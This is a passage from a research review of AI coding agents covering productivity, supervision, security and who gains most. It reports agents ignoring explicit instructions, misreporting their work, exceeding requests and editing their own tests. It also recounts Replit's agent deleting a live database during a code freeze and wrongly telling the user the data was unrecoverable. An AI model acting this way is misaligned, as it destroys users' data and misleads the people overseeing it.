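Vibe coding cost almost three times as much per line as collaboration, so collaboration seems cheaper, but the calculation divides the agent's cost by all the committed lines, including those the person typed. If an agent writes 100 lines for $2 and a developer adds another 100 by hand, the calculated cost falls to $1 per 100 lines, although the agent was no cheaper and the developer's labour counts as free. The session times also leave out coding that a person does before or after the session. Vibe coding still cost more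 after the researchers adjusted for the type of request and project, but that adjustment doesn't include the cost of the human work. The researchers could match sessions cleanly to commits in only 47.7% of cases.

To check security, the researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, before and after each commit. Vibe coding introduced one new warning per roughly 2,100 lines, compared with one per 8,300 lines in human-only commits. A warning only indicates a possible weakness. A third of the new warnings were for a single pattern, in which an automated script refers to an outside component by a label that can later point to different code.

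The averages also suggest that the groups are hard to compare. Across all commits, the rate was 0.13 warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. The average could be that low only if vibe-coded commits supplied no more than a few per cent of the lines, even though they accounted for 41% of sessions. The other commits must therefore have been much larger on average. Some may have included copied or automatically generated files, which could make human coding look safer per line than it is.

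The developers chose when to write code themselves and when to leave it to the agent. They may have vibe coded new web apps, which give attackers more ways in, and edited old libraries by hand. The higher rate is a good reason to scan agent-written code, but it doesn't show that writing more of the same program by hand would make it safer. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to the different modes.

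### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Logs from Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, suggest that people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

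Anthropic thinks that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of expert judgement. The most common reason for interrupting, to supply missing technical context or a correction, accounted for only 32% of cases, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

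The default settings also explain part of the pattern. Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, and some people take a while to change it. The comparison may also reflect who stays with the product. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

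The study measures experience with Claude Code, not with programming, so a novice programmer could have reached 750 sessions while an engineer with 20 years' experience could be on their first. Anthropic has separately examined whether people without coding experience can direct the agent successfully, using a different set of about 400,000 sessions.

Long unsupervised runs were getting longer but remained rare. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 25 minutes or so in October 2025 and at least 45 in January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. In SWE-chat, which runs to September 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds. Faster models and simple questions may partly explain why turns were so short.

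Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues against asking people to approve every action. In auto mode, a second AI check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The company reports that users approve 97% of ordinary permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. It also paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

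The company was defending a change to its own product, and the testers, who had none of their own files at risk, might have been more careful at work. Even so, the decline over the session fits people's ordinary tendency to stop reading a question when the answer is nearly always yes.

Users scrutinize plans much more than permission requests. Anthropic found that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. SWE-chat reports a similar pattern in interruptions. Finishing a plan and asking to begin accounts for only 0.1% of the agent's actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Both findings come from Claude Code users, not specifically from professionals, but they match the behavior of the developers Huang studied, who wrote or revised a plan before letting the agent start.

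Developers can't replace permission checks by reviewing the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some actions, such as running a command or reading a secret, may never appear in a code change. An engineer could read every line of the diff without learning that the agent had opened a file of passwords.

### Which mistakes do people catch?

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what users were correcting. They searched 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. Of these sessions, 5,785 come from an early version of SWE-chat, so the two studies partly overlap. The rest come from chat histories that developers had published with their projects.

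An AI model identified 16,118 cases, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The researchers compared agents inside a code editor with agents in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. A case could involve more than one kind of failure:

| What the agent did | All cases | Code editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
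| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| Used a malformed command or tool request | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code was only the fourth most common complaint. When one developer asked for long results to appear in pages, the agent misread the request and built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled. Anyone who opened the program could have spotted that mistake. Other failures took technical knowledge to recognise. One developer asked for a minimal database change that would let a single column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration, though the finished program might have looked the same either way.

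The study misses mistakes that nobody noticed or that someone fixed without telling the agent. It therefore probably undercounts subtle errors in code, so people who never read the code shouldn't take reassurance from the table.

In 90.5% of the cases, the developer lost time or trust but the project wasn't damaged. Only 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. In the terminal, a larger share of the damaging cases extended beyond the code to the wider project or outside systems. Developers often give terminal agents broader jobs, including putting software online, so the terminal itself may not be the cause.

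Tang and colleagues report that the conversation showed a fix in only 9.33% of cases, and that 91.49% of those fixes came only after the developer corrected the agent. The second figure is weaker evidence that agents need supervision than it appears, because it follows partly from the method. A case counted only if a developer objected, so a mistake that the agent caught by itself would usually not have entered the data.

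Complaints per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, which could mean that agents improved, that people checked less, or both. A growing share of complaints were that agents had not followed instructions or had reported their work inaccurately. Inaccurate reports are a particular problem for people who want to check only results, because the agent's summary is often the first thing they see.

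### From checking steps to checking results

Experienced developers seem to be moving away from approving each action an agent takes. It is much less clear whether they are also giving up reading the code, because the logs record what people type but not what they read.

The amount of code makes close reading harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading 20,000 lines in a 40-hour week would mean reading 500 lines an hour. This is one person's estimate, reported second-hand, but it shows why a method that worked in 2025 may stop working as output increases.

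A larger survey also supports this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% called code review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review the code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck. Even so, the 26% figure is evidence against the view that professional review is continuing as before.

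A wider change in the industry, not just the use of agents, may be affecting how developers review code. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. However, developers in this comparison group could have used AI without leaving a trace, which would hide some of the agents' effect.

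Awan also found that after developers adopted agents, testing increased slightly and descriptions of proposed changes became 76.8% longer. The increase in testing is consistent with developers moving from checking steps to checking results. The longer descriptions are weaker evidence of care, because agents may have written many of them.

Tests let a developer check far more behaviour than anyone could try by hand. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* quotes one developer whose project has 1,500 tests. The agent runs the relevant ones after a change and the whole set at the end. Another developer, Steinberger, tells his agent to write tests after each feature or fix, though he thinks AI generally writes poor ones. Ronacher also finds agents' tests lacking.

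Their doubts matter because an agent that misunderstands a request can repeat the mistake in the tests. If it wrongly treats an order as late only after the delivery date, it may write a test that checks for that, and the test will pass. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* adds that agents may modify their own tests. Someone still has to decide what the tests should check and notice if they change.

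Even Monperrus, who wants to end most human code review, would keep people involved when a change depends on requirements that agents can't access. This is likely to be common in professional work, because a customer's needs or the reason for an odd rule may exist only in someone's memory. Huang's respondents had the same worry in 2025, when they judged agents unsuitable for business rules by 15 to 2. A better model can write more reliable code from the information it has, but it would still lack these requirements unless someone supplied them.

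The evidence so far suggests that professionals still work differently from casual users, though approving commands and typing code now account for less of the difference. Professionals put more effort into planning beforehand and testing afterwards. How much code they read in between probably varies with the task, as it did among the developers Huang watched. An engineer who neither tests a fix nor reads its code knows little more about it than the shop owner who counts the rows in an exported spreadsheet knows about the export.

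## Can people without programming training get the same results?

In a large study by Anthropic, people who don't work in software finished coding tasks with an agent almost as often as people who do. But the study followed each task only to the end of the session, and many of the people outside software may have known how to program. Few studies cover complete beginners, and the evidence about what happens later to unreviewed software is more worrying.

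### How Anthropic measured success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each transcript, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

The model inferred each person's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and legal or clinical documents in the project. Anthropic told it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

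It also rated the person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct them. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used the language Python can still count as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at month end.

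Finally, the model judged whether the person had done what they set out to do. Anthropic called a success "verified" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the person's explicit confirmation. Many useful sessions leave no such evidence, so a verified success rate of 30% doesn't mean the other 70% failed.

### Job title and command of the task

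Among sessions that added or changed code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. With partial successes included, the rates were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of software workers, and managers slightly outperformed software workers. Managers may be good at directing an agent, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to say when they get what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

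Expertise at the task made a much bigger difference:

| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

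These rates come from comparing sessions from the same month with the same subject, kind of work and estimated value, and they adjust for whether the person worked in software. "Trouble" includes errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and signs of frustration. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed outright and produced no code, which is a rough measure of giving up because some sessions never needed code.

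Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the task was nearly as useful as mastery.

The results for occupation and expertise are consistent because expertise here means knowing the task well, not having a coding job. Most people presumably use an agent for work they already understand, and an accountant who knows the reconciliation rules can direct it well without knowing Python. The agent also makes most of the decisions that require programming knowledge. Anthropic had the model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

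Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap came from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the work, the occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

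Anthropic concludes that "domain expertise, and not coding proficiency" makes people more effective with the tool, but its measure doesn't clearly separate the two. The company's example of an expert is someone with deep knowledge of the codebase and the technical environment, which is largely programming knowledge. The model also judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so the finding may be partly circular. If a session goes badly and the agent keeps correcting the user, the user will look like a novice partly because the session went badly.

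### Does this mean one tool is enough?

Everyone in the study used the same product, so the results suggest that one tool can work for both lawyers and engineers. They can't show whether the lawyers would have done better, or checked their work more carefully, with a tool designed for them.

The 29% success rate is for people with jobs outside software, some of whom could probably have written the code themselves. The largest groups after software workers included business and finance, management, and the sciences, and many scientists learn to program without becoming engineers.

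The groups may also have attempted different kinds of work. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals who had all tried vibe coding, defined as generating software from natural-language prompts and judging it mainly by running it. Among the professionals, 69% used it for work, compared with 28% of the non-developers, who mostly used it for hobbies and personal projects. Professionals were also about twice as likely to use it for production work (33% to 17%). Anthropic adjusted its expertise figures for the kind and value of the work, but its occupation figures appear to be unadjusted. If engineers take on harder tasks, similar success rates could hide a difference in ability.

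People without technical jobs who choose Claude Code, a tool first built for developers, are probably unusual too. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 78% of the non-developers used ChatGPT for vibe coding and only 6% used Claude. Someone who tried a coding agent, found it baffling and stopped using it would contribute few sessions to Anthropic's data.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits commercially if anyone who knows their own job can use it. The company checked some of the model's classifications against automatic records. For example, over 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This confirms the model could identify what kind of work was being done, but not that the work was good.

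The study's most serious limit is that it doesn't follow the code after the session ends. Anthropic says it can't tell whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. If a user writes "great, that works", the session can count as a verified success even if the program loses data a month later. Casual users may be more exposed to this problem than engineers, whose changes often have to pass other people's tests and reviews after the session.

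The five-point gap in success rates between software workers and others stayed the same over the seven months, although both groups' rates rose. Anyone who thinks a single tool will be enough would expect the gap to close as agents improve, but it hadn't begun to. However, seven months is a short time, and new users kept joining. The work also changed, as the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%.

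### Independent tests

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) tested 100 students from two universities in Zurich under controlled conditions. The students built small web applications by chatting with an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. They could use the application but never saw the code. They had to copy a sample application, add a feature to another, and build a third designed to be hard to describe except feature by feature. A researcher scored the results without knowing whose they were. The average score was 45% of the maximum.

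Students who knew more computer science got better results with the agent, even though none of them could read or edit the code. The correlation between their computer science test scores and their results was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for writing skill was 0.29. After the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability, the correlation was still 0.28 for computer science but fell to 0.19 for writing, which was no longer statistically significant. Practice with chatbots doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because students who used language models more often did slightly worse.

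Anthropic's finding that having a coding job matters little can still be right. The students in Zurich all worked on the same tasks, which the researchers had set, so none of them could draw on knowledge of their own work, as an accountant can when she automates her own reconciliation. Under those conditions, programming knowledge helped, perhaps because it teaches people to break a problem into parts and describe each one exactly.

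Computer science and writing scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation in results, a moderate effect. The experiment provides little evidence about complete beginners, because every student had taken an introductory computer science course. The model it used dates from May 2025.

The survey by Fawzy and colleagues included people with no formal programming training. They rated the quality of AI-written code much as professionals did, and were just as likely to agree that it can look right but behave wrongly. But they were more likely to prompt again instead of debugging, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. Some non-developers said they never checked it, but no professionals said this.

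Being a professional may matter less than regular practice. After the researchers accounted for how much people vibe coded, how long they had been doing it and how much they coded without it, the experience group no longer predicted these habits. People who coded more on their own checked more often, whichever group they were in. The answers are self-reported, though, and the groups were not clearly separated. Of the 96 participants the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire, 26% had put themselves in a different group four weeks before.

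Other studies show that non-programmers can finish something useful, but don't compare them with engineers. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a professor of primary-school studies with no software background wrote a specification, had Google's tool build the application, tested it and got the bugs fixed, all in Romanian. It also reports that the tool still made significant mistakes. The professor co-wrote the paper and is enthusiastic about digital tools, so she had more patience than most people would.

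*AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes an application that medical physicists built to track the radioactive seeds used in cancer treatment. Colleagues with very little coding experience later modified it, and the physicists kept oversight throughout. This is one hospital's account of its own work, but it's a good example of people making software for a task they understand well.

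*AppLooper* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which 30 people built applications from their own ideas. Twenty were from outside computing, and the group rated its own programming experience at 1.5 out of 5 on average. But the trial compared two arrangements of agents, not users with and without programming training, and it relied on participants' opinions of their own applications.

The question still needs a trial in which engineers and people with no training build the same software from problems that both understand, and independent testers examine it several months later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, suggests why the delay matters. Working with an agent hid differences in the students' background skill at first, but they understood the code less well, which made it harder for them to extend. Siddeeq and colleagues found that most comparable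 sources report higher maintenance costs over longer periods, but rated this evidence as weak because some sources report the opposite.

### Software that only looks finished

Someone who can't read code has to judge an application by using it. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults that this kind of check could miss. The researchers had three systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and the app builder Lovable, each make four web applications, then asked for new features and other changes. The applications ran and looked plausible, but the researchers found 23 distinct faults.

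All three systems made an image gallery that saved a user's favourites by their position on the page, so after a reload the favourites could point to different pictures. All three also built a scheduling application that limited each speaker to one slot, then dropped that limit when a later request allowed several speakers to share a slot. To notice this, a user would have to retest a limit that had worked earlier.

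Some faults were easier to spot. In all three galleries, clicking a small picture opened the wrong large one. The researchers wrote the prompts and did the checking themselves, so the study doesn't show how many faults a casual user would have found.

The researchers also built a tool that lets people check more without reading code. The user selects parts of the screen to state what should happen, for example that pressing "Apply" must change the total. The tool analyses the code to see whether that will happen. It caught all 30 faults they had planted, while the best of three AI models caught 26. It could fully express only 11 of the 23 faults from the first part of the study, so people would still need other checks.

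Security flaws are even harder to notice, because an application can do everything its maker wants and still be open to attack. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 live web applications, each with at least 90% of its lines written by AI. Agents searched every application for weaknesses, and people with security expertise reviewed the weaknesses that automatic checks had not ruled out. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of which they rated critical or high in severity, and 91% of the applications had at least one vulnerability.

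These figures show that agents often produce insecure applications and that people put them online anyway. They don't show how casual users compare with professionals, since experienced engineers may have made some of the applications. The audit also had no comparison group of software written by hand. SWE-chat did have one and found more security warnings in agent-written code, but its groups of commits were hard to compare. Deng and colleagues found that better prompts and a harness designed for security both reduced security problems, though neither eliminated them. An engineer might know to write such a prompt, while a casual user would probably depend on the harness.

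An application can leak data even if its code has no flaws. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with four popular tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. The researchers said some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. Axios confirmed several cases, including one that exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

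The companies objected that a public application isn't a security breach. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users can make an application private with one click, and Wix, which owns another of the tools, said the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Both points are fair, but the privacy setting only helps users who know that their application is public.

### Two missing safeguards

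Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in January 2026. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. On 31 January the security company Wiz told Moltbook's team that anyone on the internet could read private data in the site's database, and within hours Wiz found that outsiders could also change any post. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages, and 1.5 million access tokens that would have let an attacker take over any account.

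Moltbook's database lacked row-level security, the rules that control which records each visitor may read or change. Its web pages contained a database key of a kind that the database's host expects customers to publish. Such a key is harmless when the rules are in place, but without them it gave access to the whole database. Wiz sells security products, but another researcher found the same fault independently.

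Moltbook's founder couldn't have told from the screen that the rules were missing. An access rule would probably count as what Anthropic calls an execution decision, which people mostly leave to the agent, and someone who has never heard of row-level security is unlikely to ask for it. Deng and colleagues cite an official vulnerability record for the same weakness in sites made with Lovable. The repair also took expertise, as Moltbook's team needed several rounds of fixes over about three hours, and Wiz found more exposed data along the way.

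In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database that held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days using the agent to build an application. The deletion happened during a "code freeze", when Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. According to SaaStr, he had given it eleven warnings in capital letters.

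The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). He later said he should have challenged what the agent told him.

Here the missing safeguard was a separate database for development. Professional teams normally build and test on a copy so that a mistake can't affect real customers' records. Replit used one database for both, a possibility that SaaStr admits had never occurred to the team. Lemkin wasn't a typical beginner, which makes the case more worrying for people who know less about software. He had tried to protect the data with instructions, which the agent could ignore. Denying the agent permission to change the database would have prevented the deletion.

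Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and live databases, make it easier to restore earlier versions and add a mode for planning without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and a published application has its own database. Replit gives the agent a read-only copy of live data. These protections apply even if users don't know they need them.

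## Do experienced developers gain more than beginners?

The best-known experiments on autocomplete suggest that newer developers gained the most from it, while some later studies suggest that experience helps people get more out of AI. Neither finding is secure, because the early differences could be due to chance and the studies define experience and output differently.

### Levelling and amplifying

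A tool levels differences in skill if beginners gain most from it, and amplifies them if experts do. Which of these it does can depend on whether gains are measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose a beginner finishes 4 tasks a week and an expert 10, and a new tool raises their output to 6 and 13. The beginner has gained 50% and the expert 30%, so the tool narrows the difference in relative terms, but the absolute gap has grown from 6 tasks to 7. Researchers usually report percentages, so their results are mostly about relative gains.

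The people who do best with a tool may not be the ones who gain most from it. Anthropic found that novices at a task succeed less often with Claude Code than people who know the task, but the study didn't measure how either group would have done without the agent. The novices may still have gained more if they would have failed without it.

Autocomplete and agents may differ in whom they help most. Autocomplete supplies the next few lines, while the programmer still decides what to build and where the code belongs. It should help most when someone can't remember a function's name or the order of its inputs, which an expert usually knows. An agent takes on a whole task, so a person has to describe the task, divide it up and judge the result, and people get better at all three with experience. But an agent also installs software, reads error messages and tries again, and beginners lose a lot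 of time on those chores. Agents, like autocomplete, could therefore narrow the gap between beginners and experts.

### Copilot at three companies

Between September 2022 and December 2023, three companies gave GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, to randomly chosen developers before the rest could use it. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. The experiments began with 1,746 developers at Microsoft, 320 at the consulting firm Accenture and 3,054 at a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer.

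The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before they join the main program. Developers who used Copilot completed an estimated 26% more pull requests each week. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Data from that experiment suggested a fall in output, and including them lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

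Only Microsoft's data included each developer's level and length of service:

| Comparison at Microsoft | Gain in pull requests, lower group | Gain in pull requests, higher group | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Output before the experiment | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

The lower group gained more in every comparison, but a p-value of 0.13 means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The first row also groups developers by time at Microsoft rather than by time as a programmer. The cutoff was somewhere between two and four years, so a recent hire with 20 years' experience elsewhere counted as new.

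Newer staff were also more likely to try Copilot (82% did, against 72% of longer-serving staff) and to keep using it. In a second comparison, Cui and colleagues included everyone Microsoft had offered the tool, whether or not they used it. Pull requests rose by 15% among newer staff and fell by 5% among longer-serving staff, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that handing out licences helped newer staff more, but weaker evidence that the tool itself did, because the result depends on both how many people used Copilot and how much it helped them.

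These gains were much smaller than those reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In that earlier trial, programmers built a simple web server as fast as they could, and Copilot cut the time by more than half. Cui and colleagues point out that some real tasks suit Copilot less well and that coding is only part of a developer's job. Two of the six researchers on Cui's team worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot.

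### Experts who were slower with AI

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, tested experts on programs they knew very well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

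Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was available, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

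Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and subsets of the data. AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew better. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They also said the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project. The trial was too small to confirm any of these causes separately.

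The study included no beginners, so it can't show that they would have gained more. It does show that someone who already knows exactly what to change may have little to gain from asking an AI to do it. It also gives a reason to distrust developers' estimates of their own gains in surveys, since these developers had spent hours with the tools and still misjudged whether the tools helped or hindered them.

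### Developers who won't work without it

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task times in either group.

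The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the study would randomly bar them from using it on half their tasks. Others joined but withheld certain tasks, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed admitted doing this. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI, so the data missed those 90% savings. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to "no AI". METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

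METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Timing tasks had also become difficult, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

The refusals show how much these developers had come to prefer AI, but not how much faster it made them, because the developers in the first trial had also liked a tool that was slowing them down. The second experiment is also no better than the first for comparing experts with beginners, because its participants had a median of 10 years' experience.

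### Do agents reward experience?

In November 2025, Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, published a study of what happened when an agent became the default way to generate code in Cursor. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* gives the main results. Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that didn't, and estimated that the agent led the first group to merge 39% more changes each week. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't change significantly over the next six months.

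Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary of Cursor's account of the study, adds that the average merged change stayed about the same size, so developers had probably not just split the same work into smaller pieces. But the comparison group had only eight organisations, and the data came from the company whose product Sarkar was studying.

The 39% is an average for whole organisations. Sarkar also looked at how often individuals accepted the agent's code. Every additional 6.6 years of work experience came with a 6% higher acceptance rate, even after he accounted for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted more suggestions. Microsoft's Copilot data show a similar pattern, but the difference is small. Developers with lower previous output accepted 25.9% of suggestions, and the others accepted 24.2%.

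Sarkar attributes the difference to experienced people giving an agent clearer tasks. They were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code (1.6 percentage points for every 6.6 years of experience), and people who planned first accepted more of what the agent wrote.

Acceptance rates are probably a poor measure of how much anyone gains from a coding agent, because people can accept code without checking it. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. This is probably not because designers are better judges of code. They may have set easier tasks or looked less closely.

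Daniotti et al. (2026) measured output more directly and found a statistically significant gain only among experienced developers. Their study, published in *Science*, used a program trained to recognise AI-written Python functions in over 30 million commits that about 160,000 developers made between 2019 and 2024. They then compared each American developer's output at times of heavier and lighter AI use. An increase from no AI-written code to 29%, the US average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more among experienced developers. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced.

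Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. Their data end before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, so developers were mostly using autocomplete and chat assistants. If autocomplete helps beginners more and agents help experienced developers more, this study should have found that beginners gained more, but it did not.

The study measures experience by years on GitHub, but a skilled engineer may have joined recently. It is also observational, so something else, such as starting a new project, may lead a developer both to write more code and to use more AI. The detector's errors probably make the estimated gains too small.

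Differences in who adopts AI don't seem to explain experienced developers' advantage either. The newsletter writer aleximas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that skilled workers could pull ahead across the economy because they adopt AI more readily, even if it helps less skilled users more. But in both Daniotti's data and Microsoft's, newer developers adopted AI more readily.

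### What counts as output?

Almost any gain looks large if the researcher counts lines of code, and much smaller if the researcher counts finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

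| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions of the finished software) | 1.3 |

The researchers attribute the decline to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half checking and releasing it. If an agent made the writing instant, the team could at most double its output. The gains shrank further once software reached the public. The supply of new apps generally grew in four large app marketplaces, but total use of those apps in their first three months did not.

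Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, but that doesn't necessarily mean beginners gain more. Someone who rarely commits code may be a senior engineer who spends the week in meetings. Less active developers also start from a lower base, so a few extra commits are a larger percentage increase.

Lines of code can be a misleading measure of productivity. When developers in METR's 2025 trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast a task would take, but they finished more slowly.

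The choice of measure could also bias comparisons between juniors and seniors. If an agent helps junior staff submit more pull requests, senior staff have more to review. Counting pull requests would show a gain for the juniors but miss the seniors' extra reviewing, or even show a loss for the seniors if they had less time to write code. The Copilot experiments can't rule this out.

A study's findings also depend on when it stops measuring. If *(Im)Paired Programming* had ended with the first task, it would have missed the trouble people later had extending their code.

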